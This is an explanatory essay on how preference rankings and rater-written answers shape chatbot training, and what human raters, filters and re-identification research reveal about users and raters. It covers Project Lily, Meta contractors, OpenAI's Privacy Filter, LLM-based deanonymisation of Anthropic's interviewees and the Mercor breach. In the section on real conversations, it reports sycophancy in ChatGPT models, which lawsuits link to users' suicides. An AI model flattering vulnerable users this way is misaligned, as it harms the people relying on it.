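A response's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown since training began. At the start, no probabilities have changed, so each response in a pair has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The program then raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It makes larger adjustments for pairs in which the other response has the higher implied reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting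 could cause a model to degenerate.

DPO still needs the frozen copy π₀ and a fixed set of preference pairs, but it doesn't use a separate reward model or a value model, and it doesn't generate new responses during training. It therefore takes much less compute and is much easier to run. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and the openly documented Tülu 3 both used it.

A weakness of DPO is that training can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one falls further, because the loss depends on the gap between them. Lambert reports a suggestion that the lost probability goes to responses no one ranked. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO in their own tests, which used models of up to 6 billion weights. Lambert interprets several later comparisons as showing DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but considers the choice of algorithm far less important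 than the data and the initial model.

### What each route carries into the weights

Four responses can be ranked in 24 different orders if there are no ties, so a ranking of four holds at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The ranking supplies six pairs but holds less than six bits because some results follow from others. If B beats D and D beats A, for example, B must also beat A. Allowing ties, as InstructGPT's raters could, increases the number of possible orders to 75 and the maximum to about 6.2 bits. A ranking of nine responses without ties supplies 36 pairs but holds at most 18.5 bits.

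An example answer written by a rater holds far more information than a ranking. If the model gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of one in four, the answer contains 200 bits that the model has yet to learn, more than 40 times the maximum for a ranking of four answers. This information includes the rater's phrasing, any personal anecdote and any detail copied from the prompt.

The low figure for a ranking covers only the rater's contribution. Training also uses the text the ranking refers to, because the ranking is useless without it. Every method uses the prompt as input, but the methods differ in how the rest of the data affects the weights.

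| Method | Responses used in training | What the rater supplies | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The exemplar answer, as wording to reproduce | The full text | The chatbot's |
| Reward model | All ranked responses, as text to score | The order | The reward model's |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected responses, as wording to make more or less likely | The order | The chatbot's |
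| PPO | The chatbot's own new responses | Nothing directly; the order acts through the scores | The chatbot's and the value model's |

DPO uses the ranked responses to directly train the chatbot that the public will use. PPO uses the same records to train a reward model, which a company can keep private, and the chatbot receives only that model's scores for text it has just written. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives this separation as the main intuition for expecting PPO to make a chatbot less vulnerable to attacks that test whether a record was in its preference data.

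The separation is only partial, because the nurse's question might appear among both the ranked prompts and the PPO prompts. Lambert notes that Ouyang and colleagues did not document whether they reused prompts in this way. If her question is in the PPO set, the chatbot will write new answers to it, and those answers may mention her epilepsy. A high score would then make those words more likely after a prompt like hers, even if no rater had ever seen it.

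PPO also does not erase earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's chatbot was trained on example answers written by raters, so their sentences affected the final model directly, regardless of how their rankings were used.

### How newer methods alter the path

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. GRPO removes PPO's value model. The chatbot writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If the chatbot had just written the nurse's four answers, their average score would be 0.325. B's advantage would be about 1.2, D's 0.5, A's −0.2 and C's −1.5, and every token in an answer would receive that answer's value. The chatbot still trains on prompts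 and its own responses, but it usually produces more responses to each prompt, which gives a private detail in the prompt more chances to appear in the training text.

The score can also come from a rubric, in which case no rater has to rank anything. A model often writes the criteria separately for each prompt. That model still has to process the prompt, and personal details from it can end up in the criteria too. One set of instructions for science questions that Lambert reproduces requires every criterion to make sense without outside information. Under that rule, a criterion for the nurse's prompt might well require the answer to address telling a manager about epilepsy.

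Some preference pairs no longer record a judgement. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models, the developers took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, because they believed that what mattered was a clear difference in quality. DPO works the same way on these pairs as on pairs ranked by a rater.

Many recipes for reasoning models also drop the KL penalty, because their rewards are harder to exploit and developers want the model to explore further. Without the penalty, the formula for the ideal solution no longer ties the model to its starting point, which weakens the argument that rewards only adjust existing probabilities.

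In some 2026 recipes, rankings change the weights of models that the public does not use. The developer trains several specialist models, each with its own examples and rewards, and then trains a final model to match their token probabilities on text that the final model writes. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. A ranking used to train one specialist would affect the final model only through that specialist's probabilities. These give feedback on every token, so they can convey much more detail than a single score for a whole response.

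## What raters can read in users' conversations

A rater can learn about the nurse's epilepsy from her message even if the resulting ranking never affects a model, for example because quality control discards it or the developer abandons the project. This is an example of human access, which means that a person reads the text of a conversation, whether or not the text later leaks or the reader learns who wrote it.

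Under this definition, a rater has had access to a conversation only if they have read some of it, even if they looked briefly and then skipped the task. If a developer lets 300 people open a store of conversations and they open a tenth of it, nobody has had access to the rest, though all the users risked having their conversations read.

### Breaches, automation and abuse review

A breach exposes data to someone who has no permission to see it, such as a thief or a stranger who finds a badly shared link. Raters do have permission, so a company can truthfully report that it has had no breach while hundreds of people read its users' conversations. But that permission covers only the task, so a rater who photographs the nurse's message or searches online for her ward is misusing their access.

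In automated processing, software handles the text and nobody reads it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study about 1.1 million conversations. A language model sorted the messages by topic, and the research team never saw them. The team checked the model's sorting against human judgement using WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers collect their chats. Human access often follows automated processing, in which software may choose which conversations go to raters and remove some details.

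Abuse reviewers also read users' conversations, but they look for threats, fraud or broken rules. Software has often flagged the conversations they read, and a user may lose an account over what they find. Raters judge the chatbot's answer, usually in conversations where the user has done nothing to attract attention. OpenAI's help page on consumer data separates the two purposes. As of December 2026, it lists four reasons why authorised staff or service providers may read users' content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving model performance. Only the last has an exception for users who have opted out.

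### Project Lily

The fullest account of human access to chatbot conversations concerns Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for a rating programme. Cox revealed the programme through the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, drawing on internal documents, real prompts and at least one person who works with them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) lists instruction manuals, Slack channels and users' transcripts among the leaked records.

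A rater first reads the conversation, which may run to many turns, and summarises what the user wants. The rater then compares four responses, marks at least three passages in them and scores each response from 1 to 7. Writing the summary requires close reading, because a glance at the last line of the request isn't enough.

Raters mainly judge whether a response answers the prompt and how it sounds. Tech Times UK reports that they check for faults such as stock AI phrasing, condescension, emojis and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The guidelines also forbid the chatbot from pretending to have a human life. It may say that it found some information, but not offer a preference "as a chef" or claim to know what an experience is like. Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, which suggests that other teams do. One rater called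 the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour.

The project also runs separately from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm, so a rater who reads a distressed user's conversation with ChatGPT may not be someone whose job is to respond.

Raters do not see usernames, but they may see a summary of the user's memories, the facts that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations to personalise its answers. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, says the summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where in the world they may live. Tech Times UK also lists hobbies and background details. Both articles rely on 404 Media's reporting, so they are not independent sources.

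A plausible reason for showing raters the summary is that if ChatGPT used a stored fact in its answer, a rater who can't see that fact can't tell whether the answer was thoughtful or bizarre. But the summary may also expose what a user wrote in other conversations, including when the user is careful in this one. For example, it might reveal where the nurse lives even if she leaves that out this time.

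### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach raters, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter, which is particularly weak on shorter conversations. Cox's report also quotes someone who works with the prompts and doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Some users had asked the chatbot to keep a secret.

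404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. Constantin reports that the company did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the article came out.

OpenAI had disclosed human access before the article. By June 2026, its help page on consumer data listed the company's reasons for reading users' content, including model improvement, and stated that it might send "select portions of content" to service providers for data annotation. A user looking for an explanation of training could easily have missed this disclosure, because the help page whose title best fits that question, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, did not mention human readers in June or August 2026. It explained that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations and mentioned steps to reduce personal information in the training data.

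The phrase "select portions" is hard to reconcile with the whole conversations that raters saw, unless a portion means a selection from all the content OpenAI holds. OpenAI also promises to share only the minimum its service providers need. Whether sharing a memory summary fits that promise depends on how often raters need one to do the rating. The page also lists more concrete safeguards, including that people with access must have security and privacy training and that the company monitors and logs all access to user content.

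If those logs are complete, OpenAI could count how many conversations its raters have opened. It has not published the number, which does not appear in the leaked documents either. If 300 raters each read 20 conversations a day for 250 days, they would read 1.5 million in a year, or one for every 600 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The number of raters and their daily reading rate are guesses, and the selection may be far from random, but the example shows how raters could read a large number of conversations even if any one user's chance of being read is small.

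The documents also don't show how often the filter failed or whether any rater ever identified a user. The admission that sensitive details get through could mean one failure in ten conversations or one in ten thousand. The evidence shows that raters read real and sometimes sensitive conversations, but not that anyone suffered a specific harm as a result.

### What Meta's contractors reported

A year earlier, Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. They had found the work through Outlier and a similar platform, Alignerr. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that the workers saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some people wrote to the chatbot as they would to a friend or a romantic partner. Users also sent selfies and explicit photos. Two of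 the four workers had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

One worker estimated that 60% to 70% of the chats they reviewed contained identifying details. The estimate is good evidence that such details were an ordinary part of that person's work, since someone who rarely saw them would not remember them as being in most chats.

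The worker's figure is poor evidence about Meta's users in general because nobody drew the chats at random. A project on personalisation would naturally select conversations in which people talk about themselves, and Meta permits contractors on such projects to see certain personal information. This matters more than sample size, since a tally of 200 randomly chosen chats would have a margin of error of only about 7 percentage points either way. We also don't know which identifying details the worker counted, and a home address exposes a person far more than a first name does.

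The workers told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other Silicon Valley companies. This comparison may be more useful because the same people judged both, so a loose idea of "personal" would affect both. The difference could still come from the users rather than weaker filtering, since people on Facebook and Instagram are already used to talking about their lives.

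Meta did not dispute that contractors come across personal information. A spokesperson told Smith that the company limits what contractors see, instructs them on how to handle what they encounter, and prohibits unauthorised sharing or misuse on any project. The rules on handling and misuse do not prevent contractors from reading the information.

Human review of users' conversations is older than chatbots. In 2019, as Smith recalls, newspapers reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from Siri, and that thousands of Amazon's workers around the world were transcribing clips from Alexa. Microsoft's contractors heard children whose Xbox consoles had switched on by accident. Chatbot users at least mean to send their messages, but they tend to share more personal things, such as details of their marriage, than people do when they ask a voice assistant to set a timer.

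### Measured rates of disclosure

Researchers can measure disclosure more carefully in collections of chats that users agreed to share. The best known is WildChat, about a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers collect what they typed. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues developed categories for the tasks and sensitive topics in WildChat, and looked for personally identifiable information, such as names and contact details, within each kind of task.

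"Trust No Bot" found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation conversations and 16% of those about editing code, though neither task obviously involves personal disclosure. Someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, including the names of its sender and recipient, and these may well be other people's details. The paper also found that a search for identifiers misses much of what is sensitive, such as users' detailed descriptions of their sexual preferences and drug habits.

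These percentages apply to particular tasks, so they can't be compared with the Meta worker's figure of 60% to 70%, which covered all the chats that person reviewed. WildChat's users were also unusual. They had sought out a free service, which might have attracted people with unusual uses for it. They had also been told about the collection, which might have made them more guarded, yet they still disclosed a great deal.

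Chatterji and colleagues' figures for ordinary ChatGPT users suggest a lower rate, although they measure something different. The researchers classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT was handling 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so that share would be more than 300 million messages a week. A message's topic is also a poor guide to what it reveals. The nurse's question could reasonably be classed as a request for practical advice or for help with writing, and neither category would indicate the most sensitive fact in it.

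### What Google and Anthropic state

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* is the most explicit of the companies' own documents. Human reviewers, some from outside firms, read a subset of conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot. They assess whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms, and warns people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

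Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type and location, even if the user deletes the conversation from their history. It also still uses human reviewers for safety when a user has turned off the setting that lets Google use their chats to improve its AI.

Even with that setting off, when a user submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, including uploads and material from connected apps, and specially trained teams review it. A complaint about one answer at noon could therefore include a conversation from the previous evening in the review.

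Constantin reports that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review for users who have switched on its model-improvement setting. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises to separate chats from the user's ID before any review, to filter or obscure sensitive data, and to limit access to a small number of people involved in model training. It still advises users to think carefully before entering health records or passwords. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use the entire related conversation, but not raw files from connected services unless the user copies them into the chat. Anthropic may also analyse conversations flagged for safety review, whatever the user has chosen.

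Anthropic doesn't say how many people the "small number" is, or whether it includes outside workers. It does pay outside workers to choose the responses they prefer, but that alone doesn't show they read users' chats, since raters can judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves.

All these statements are companies' descriptions of their own practice. They are good evidence that human review takes place, because a company has little reason to invent it, but weaker evidence that the protections work. OpenAI also described access controls and confidentiality duties, but the public learned only from leaked documents that a rater's screen might include a summary of the user's past.

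### The argument over real conversations

OpenAI argues that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer, and that the data helps it understand what users need. This argument has considerable merit, because invented prompts are limited to the questions that occur to raters. Someone paid to imitate a worried nurse will probably write a tidy paragraph with one clear question, whereas a real nurse may talk around the subject for six messages before mentioning her epilepsy. A developer that never reads such conversations may not notice that its chatbot handles them badly.

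The best example is sycophancy, which can build up over a long conversation as a user seeks reassurance and the chatbot keeps supplying it. Cox notes that several lawsuits allege that a sycophantic OpenAI model, 4o, contributed to users' suicides. Project Lily's raters were training ChatGPT to flatter less. On this view, reading some private conversations helps protect the people who have them.

Critics reply that these conversations are both valuable and intrusive to read because people write frankly, thinking they are alone with a machine. If users don't realise that a contractor may be reading, the developer is benefiting from a misunderstanding. Some would write less openly if they knew, making the data less valuable.

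Much of the disagreement is about whether developers could use conversations from willing participants instead. Those would probably be enough for studying emojis, stock phrases and false claims to be a chef, because these faults show up in answers to almost any prompt. Sycophancy towards a vulnerable user is harder to study this way, since people who volunteer their chats may differ from people who would never share them. WildChat suggests that this difference is smaller than one might expect, as its users knew their chats were being collected and still wrote about sex and drugs. The developers' argument justifies having people read some real conversations, but it does not show that this requires hundreds of raters, or that each of them needs the user's memories as well.

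### What a rater would learn from the nurse

Suppose the nurse's conversation, including her remark about her manager and the colleague's seizure, reaches a rater with her username hidden.

| Person | What the conversation states | What a rater might infer | What a memory summary might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | She has epilepsy, works on a hospital ward and has not told her manager | She fears for her job or her standing at work | The area where she lives; earlier questions about medication or shifts |
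| Her manager | He supervises her and was unkind to a colleague after a seizure | He treats staff with health problems badly | The area where he works; earlier complaints about him |
| The colleague | He or she had a seizure at work | He or she has epilepsy too | Anything else the nurse has written about the incident |

The entries differ in reliability. The nurse is the best source on her own epilepsy, but the rater has only her word about the manager, who may remember the incident differently. The inference about the colleague could be wrong, because a single seizure can have other causes. The rater may therefore come to believe something false about the manager or the colleague, and neither will be there to correct it.

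On Project Lily, the rater would next summarise what the user wants. A reasonable summary would be "A nurse needs advice on telling a hostile manager about her epilepsy". Like a critique, this would repeat her diagnosis after the filter had run. It would also include the rater's own description of the manager as "hostile".

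## Whether a conversation is anonymous once names are removed

A rater who reads the nurse's message doesn't see her username, and a filter may have removed her name too, but the message may still not be anonymous in the strict technical sense. People often use the word more loosely for such texts. Tech Times UK, for instance, describes the conversations in Project Lily as "anonymised".

### De-identified, pseudonymous and anonymous

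A text is de-identified if someone has removed or masked the names, account details and similar identifiers in it. It is pseudonymous if a code or an invented name replaces the person's name and someone keeps a separate key linking the two. A hospital might file the nurse's medical record under the number 4471 and lock the list of numbers and names in an office. Anyone who gets the list can look up her name.

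A text is anonymous only if nobody can trace it to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use (data protection law has its own version of this test). This depends on circumstances outside the text as well as on the text itself. If a local newspaper reports next month that a nurse had a seizure at work, the same message becomes easier to trace.

Even when the username is hidden from raters, a conversation is still pseudonymous for the developer if the developer keeps a record number that links the rater's copy to the account. OpenAI (2025) states in an overview of its privacy practices that it separates conversations from accounts and filters out identifying information before training, "so that training data is not linked to individuals". It doesn't specify there whether it keeps any key linking the conversations back to accounts.

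### The nurse's message without names

Suppose the nurse wrote this:

> I'm Hannah Price, one of two night nurses on the dialysis ward in Millbrook. I have epilepsy and my manager, Alan Reed, doesn't know. He was awful to a colleague who had a seizure on the ward last winter. How do I tell him?

With both names and the town removed, a stranger on another continent learns that a night nurse somewhere has epilepsy. Someone who works at the hospital will probably recognise the incident and can then narrow the writer down to two people, or to one if the other night nurse was the colleague who had the seizure. The manager is even easier to identify, because a ward usually has only one. Anyone on shift that night will remember the colleague.

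Very few people match all of these details, even though each one fits many people. Researchers call such details indirect identifiers, as opposed to direct ones such as a name or phone number. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are together enough to single out 87% of the US population.

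### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

OpenAI released a public version of its Privacy Filter in April 2026. The filter is a language model that labels text instead of writing it, and with 1.5 billion weights it is small enough to run on a laptop. In the model card, the technical document published with it, OpenAI (2026) describes how it works:

1. For each token, the filter calculates the probability of 33 possible labels. One label means that the token is not private. The other 32 combine eight categories of private information with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, or an identifier one token long.
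2. A second procedure joins the labels into spans, which are unbroken stretches of text that each form one identifier. It picks the most plausible sequence of labels as a whole and rules out impossible ones, such as a middle without a beginning. If "Hannah" and "Price" are one token each, they should come out as the beginning and end of a name.
3. Software replaces each span with a placeholder that gives only its category.

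The eight categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The filter is supposed to mask these only when they relate to a private person, so a question about a president should keep the president's name.

OpenAI tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial texts in six languages with the personal details already marked. Of the text the filter flagged, 94.04% was marked as personal (its precision), and it found 98.04% of the marked text (its recall). On a version with corrected markings, precision was 96.79% and recall was 98.08%.

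Precision rose more than recall because the main correction was to label real identifiers that the filter had found but that were unmarked in the benchmark. OpenAI also tried using an AI model to review the filter's apparent misses, but the model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so the company left those cases unchanged.

### What 98% recall means for one conversation

If the filter catches each identifier with probability 0.9804, and its misses are independent, it catches all ten identifiers in a ten-identifier conversation with probability 0.9804¹⁰, or about 0.82. So about 18% of such conversations would keep at least one identifier.

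This calculation treats each identifier as a single token, because OpenAI's headline recall counts tokens. But a filter that masks "Hannah" and leaves "Price" has caught half the tokens without hiding the name. The model card also reports recall by language, which averages about 96%. These scores appear to count whole identifiers, since their average matches the card's overall score for whole identifiers. At 96% recall, a third of conversations with ten identifiers would keep at least part of one, though what remains may sometimes be minor, such as a house number.

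The filter's misses are also unlikely to be independent. If it doesn't recognise an unusual surname, it may well miss that name every time it appears. OpenAI lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the likely failures. In tests on artificial text in 13 other languages, recall ranged from 93% in Portuguese to 80% in Hausa.

At 98.04% recall, the filter misses an average of 0.196 of every ten identifiers, whether or not the misses cluster. The share of conversations with a miss could be anywhere from about 2%, if the filter missed all ten identifiers in each affected conversation, to 19.6%, if it never missed more than one, so the 18% figure is near the top of the range. Clustering means that fewer people are exposed, but the filter misses more of each person's identifiers, and those people are more likely to have names or languages it handles poorly.

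A bigger uncertainty is whether recall stays near 98% on conversations like the nurse's. On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, the filter's recall was 79.5%, partly because that dataset contains odd types of account number. At that rate, if each conversation contained ten identifiers and the filter missed each one independently, 90% of conversations would keep at least one. Training the filter further on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised recall to 96%.

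The filter also relies heavily on context. When a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came just before a phone number, the filter found 92% of the numbers, compared with 32% when there was no such clue. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. This may help explain why the filter struggles with short conversations, which give it fewer clues.

None of these figures measures what Project Lily's raters see, because OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter internally. That version uses a different set of labels that separates private from public information. It could be considerably better on real chats, but OpenAI has not published its recall. The company also says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

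### Details that no category covers

If the filter leaves "Alan Reed" in the text, it has made an error that better training might fix. But it leaves "epilepsy", "night nurse" and "dialysis ward" in the text even when it works as designed, because it has no category for illness or occupation. It also has no category for writing style, which can also help link two texts by the same person.

Town names are a borderline case for the filter's address category, which covers specific locations associated with a private person. OpenAI counted cities as addresses when it ran the benchmark, so the filter might well mask "Millbrook", but it would probably not mask a description such as "the only hospital in the valley".

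Raters need such details to judge the chatbot's advice, which is a good reason to leave them in. Masking every indirect identifier would protect her better but remove most of what made her conversation worth reading.

A recall score also counts every miss equally, although some details make a person much easier to identify than others. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool can score well by removing people's gender or the big city they live in, yet miss a date of birth or a small town. They therefore measured the re-identification risk remaining after using each of 12 anonymisation tools. They drew personal attributes from a US census sample, ran the tools, and had a language model try to recover the attributes from the cleaned text. If it recovered even one direct identifier, they counted the person as re-identified.

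### What language models can infer from cleaned text

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as age or occupation, that the text doesn't state. Every correct inference shortens the list of people it could be, even though it doesn't name anyone. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system in which several AI agents extracted sensitive attributes from people's pseudonymous activity with a reported accuracy of 85% to 92%.

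The same thing can happen after a filter has run. Xin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested cleaned text, including medical records and chatbot conversations. They found that an attacker who knew some harmless-looking facts about a person, such as their routine social activities, could use them to infer the person's age or history of substance use. The nurse's manager would have this kind of outside knowledge, but a random rater wouldn't. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can reveal, reduced the risk but made the text much less useful.

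### Re-identifying the scientists in Anthropic's interviews

The most direct test of whether de-identified conversations can be traced back to people used transcripts that Anthropic released in December 2025. They came from 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. An AI system conducted the interviews, and Anthropic redacted some details before releasing them.

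Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI models to pick out 24 interviewed scientists who seemed to be discussing published work, then had models with web search look for matching publications. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

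Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise on 33 of the scientists, using a different method. Their system named 11 people and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 identifications correct. Neither experiment had a list of the scientists' true identities, so both counts depend on the researchers' own checks. The identifications judged correct amount to 5% of all 125 scientists for Li and 7% for Lermen and colleagues.

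When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to releasing their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That fairly describes what redaction can do, though Li doubts that participants saw it that way. In related interviews with other workers, the interviewer had told them that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists had criticised their colleagues, much as the nurse does.

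Scientists are unusually easy to trace because the interviewer asked them to describe a recent project from start to finish, and anyone can compare those descriptions with their publications on the web. The nurse has published nothing about her epilepsy, but some chatbot users do publish text that matches their conversations. Li mentions earlier research that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-written passages. The same could happen to anyone who drafts a blog post or a press release with a chatbot.

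### How far the results extend

Lermen and colleagues also ran larger tests in which they knew the right answers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the direct identifiers, they asked an AI agent to identify each person. It got 226 right, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost between one and four dollars to process.

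That rate is probably too high for people who are trying to hide. These users had published their identities, so they may also have been careless in their posts. The agent also worked from a summary of each user's posts and comments, usually far more material than a single chat provides.

Success in linking accounts depends heavily on the information available to match. In a separate test, the researchers linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles from a fixed pool of candidates, keeping only guesses confident enough to be right 99% of the time. They found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. They found only 2.8% when linking people's accounts across film discussion groups on Reddit.

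Some de-identified text has been harder to re-identify. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles. Today's models are far stronger, so this result may not last.

These experiments show that removing names doesn't make a text anonymous, but they don't show how often people can be identified from chatbot conversations. None of them tested conversations that had passed through OpenAI's internal filter. The nurse could be much harder to identify than the scientists if the reader is a stranger with a search engine, and much easier if the reader works at her hospital.

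### From "identifiers removed" to "no one can be identified"

OpenAI's statement that its training data "is not linked to individuals" is weaker than a claim that nobody could link it. People easily slide from one to the other, and the full argument would go like this:

1. The company has cut the link between the conversation and the user's account.
2. The filter has removed every name, address and other identifier in its categories.
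3. Nothing left in the text could point to one person, even for a reader with outside knowledge or a search engine.
4. So no one can identify anybody from the conversation.

The company may well have cut the link to the account, at least for the rater, and engineers can reduce how often the filter misses an identifier. The argument fails because the remaining text can still point to one person. A request for a pancake recipe wouldn't identify anyone, but the nurse's message could, even if the filter removed every instance of the eight kinds of identifier it looks for. If the rater also sees a summary of the user's memories, it adds more details that could identify the user.

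### Contracts, access controls and motive

Defenders of human review can accept all this and still argue that the risk in practice is low. Raters work under confidentiality duties and access controls, and rules such as Meta's forbid them to misuse what they read. A rater paid by the hour to read strangers' chats also has little reason to spend time identifying one of them. Motive and effort do matter, because a text counts as anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to trace it to a person.

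The New York Times made a similar argument when it sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*, a spokesperson for the newspaper said that no user's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered anonymised samples under a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use them. OpenAI still objected, calling the demand an "invasion of user privacy" in the title of *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Confidence in these safeguards seems to depend partly on who will read the conversations.

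The defenders' reply is persuasive for deliberate searches by raters. The researchers who re-identified the scientists set out to do so, using files that anyone could download. Raters don't share that goal and aren't as free to copy the data, so the researchers' success rates can't tell us how often raters identify people.

The reply is weaker against accidental recognition, which requires no motive and can't be prevented by a rule against looking the nurse up. The chance is small. Suppose 100 people know enough to recognise her message, and raters are a random sample of 260 million American adults. Any one rater then has about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of recognising her. If raters read 1.5 million equally recognisable conversations a year, one of them would recognise somebody about every 21 months. Recognition could be much rarer than this, because most conversations are less distinctive,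 or more common if a vendor sends medical questions to raters who are nurses themselves.

Contracts also don't bind someone who reads the conversation after it is stolen or shared by mistake. That reader may be her manager, who could recognize her without searching online.

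## What the work reveals about the raters themselves

The vendor knows the name of the rater who reads the nurse's message, and many vendors collect much more personal information about raters than they need to pay them.

There are three kinds of data about raters. To recruit and pay them, vendors collect hiring data such as identity documents, face checks, CVs and bank details. Work records build up during the job and can include the time spent on each task, screenshots, quality scores and how often a rater agrees with others. The third kind is the output itself, because example answers and rankings can reveal raters' opinions, writing style, expertise and stories from their own lives.

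A thief who copies only hiring data learns who the raters are but not what they think, while a published set of rankings can reveal raters' opinions without identifying them. A vendor that holds all three layers of data can match names to opinions directly.

### Identity checks and the Mercor breach

Vendors have ordinary reasons to check identity. They pay people they never meet, and without a check, one person could open several accounts or lend an account to someone less qualified.

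Some checks require biometric data, such as a face scan, as well as a passport. In a French report of October 2026, European workers who train AI models told interviewers that they often had to give their employer such data. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026), a Norwegian newspaper article about the report, adds that AI companies shared workers' sensitive information with other companies. Interviews like these can show that a practice exists, but not how many vendors follow it.

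The 2026 breach at Mercor gives an idea of how much hiring data one vendor can hold. Mercor hires contractors to give feedback on AI models, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed the breach at the start of April. Someone had planted malware in LiteLLM, open-source software that links applications to AI services. Mercor told its raters in a letter dated 25 June, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder had downloaded personal data.

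The letter had a space for the types of data taken from each recipient, but the copy that Massachusetts published leaves it blank. More detailed figures come from a lawsuit. According to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about the case, the plaintiffs allege the loss of:

- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including CVs, contact details and Social Security numbers
- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government identity documents
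- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data.

The total, about 4.15 terabytes, roughly matches the four terabytes that Alger (2026) gave in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the complaint relies on public reporting and both figures may come from the hackers. The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

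Workers filed at least seven class actions within weeks, as Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. They allege that the breach also exposed facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims and calls them speculative.

Mercor told The Record that its security team had moved promptly to contain the incident. The company emailed raters about the breach in early April, but they didn't learn until late June which of their data the intruder had taken. Mercor then offered them two years of free credit monitoring. That should help if a criminal takes out a loan with a stolen Social Security number, but it does little about a stolen face scan, which a rater can't replace the way they could a bank card.

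### What vendors record during the work

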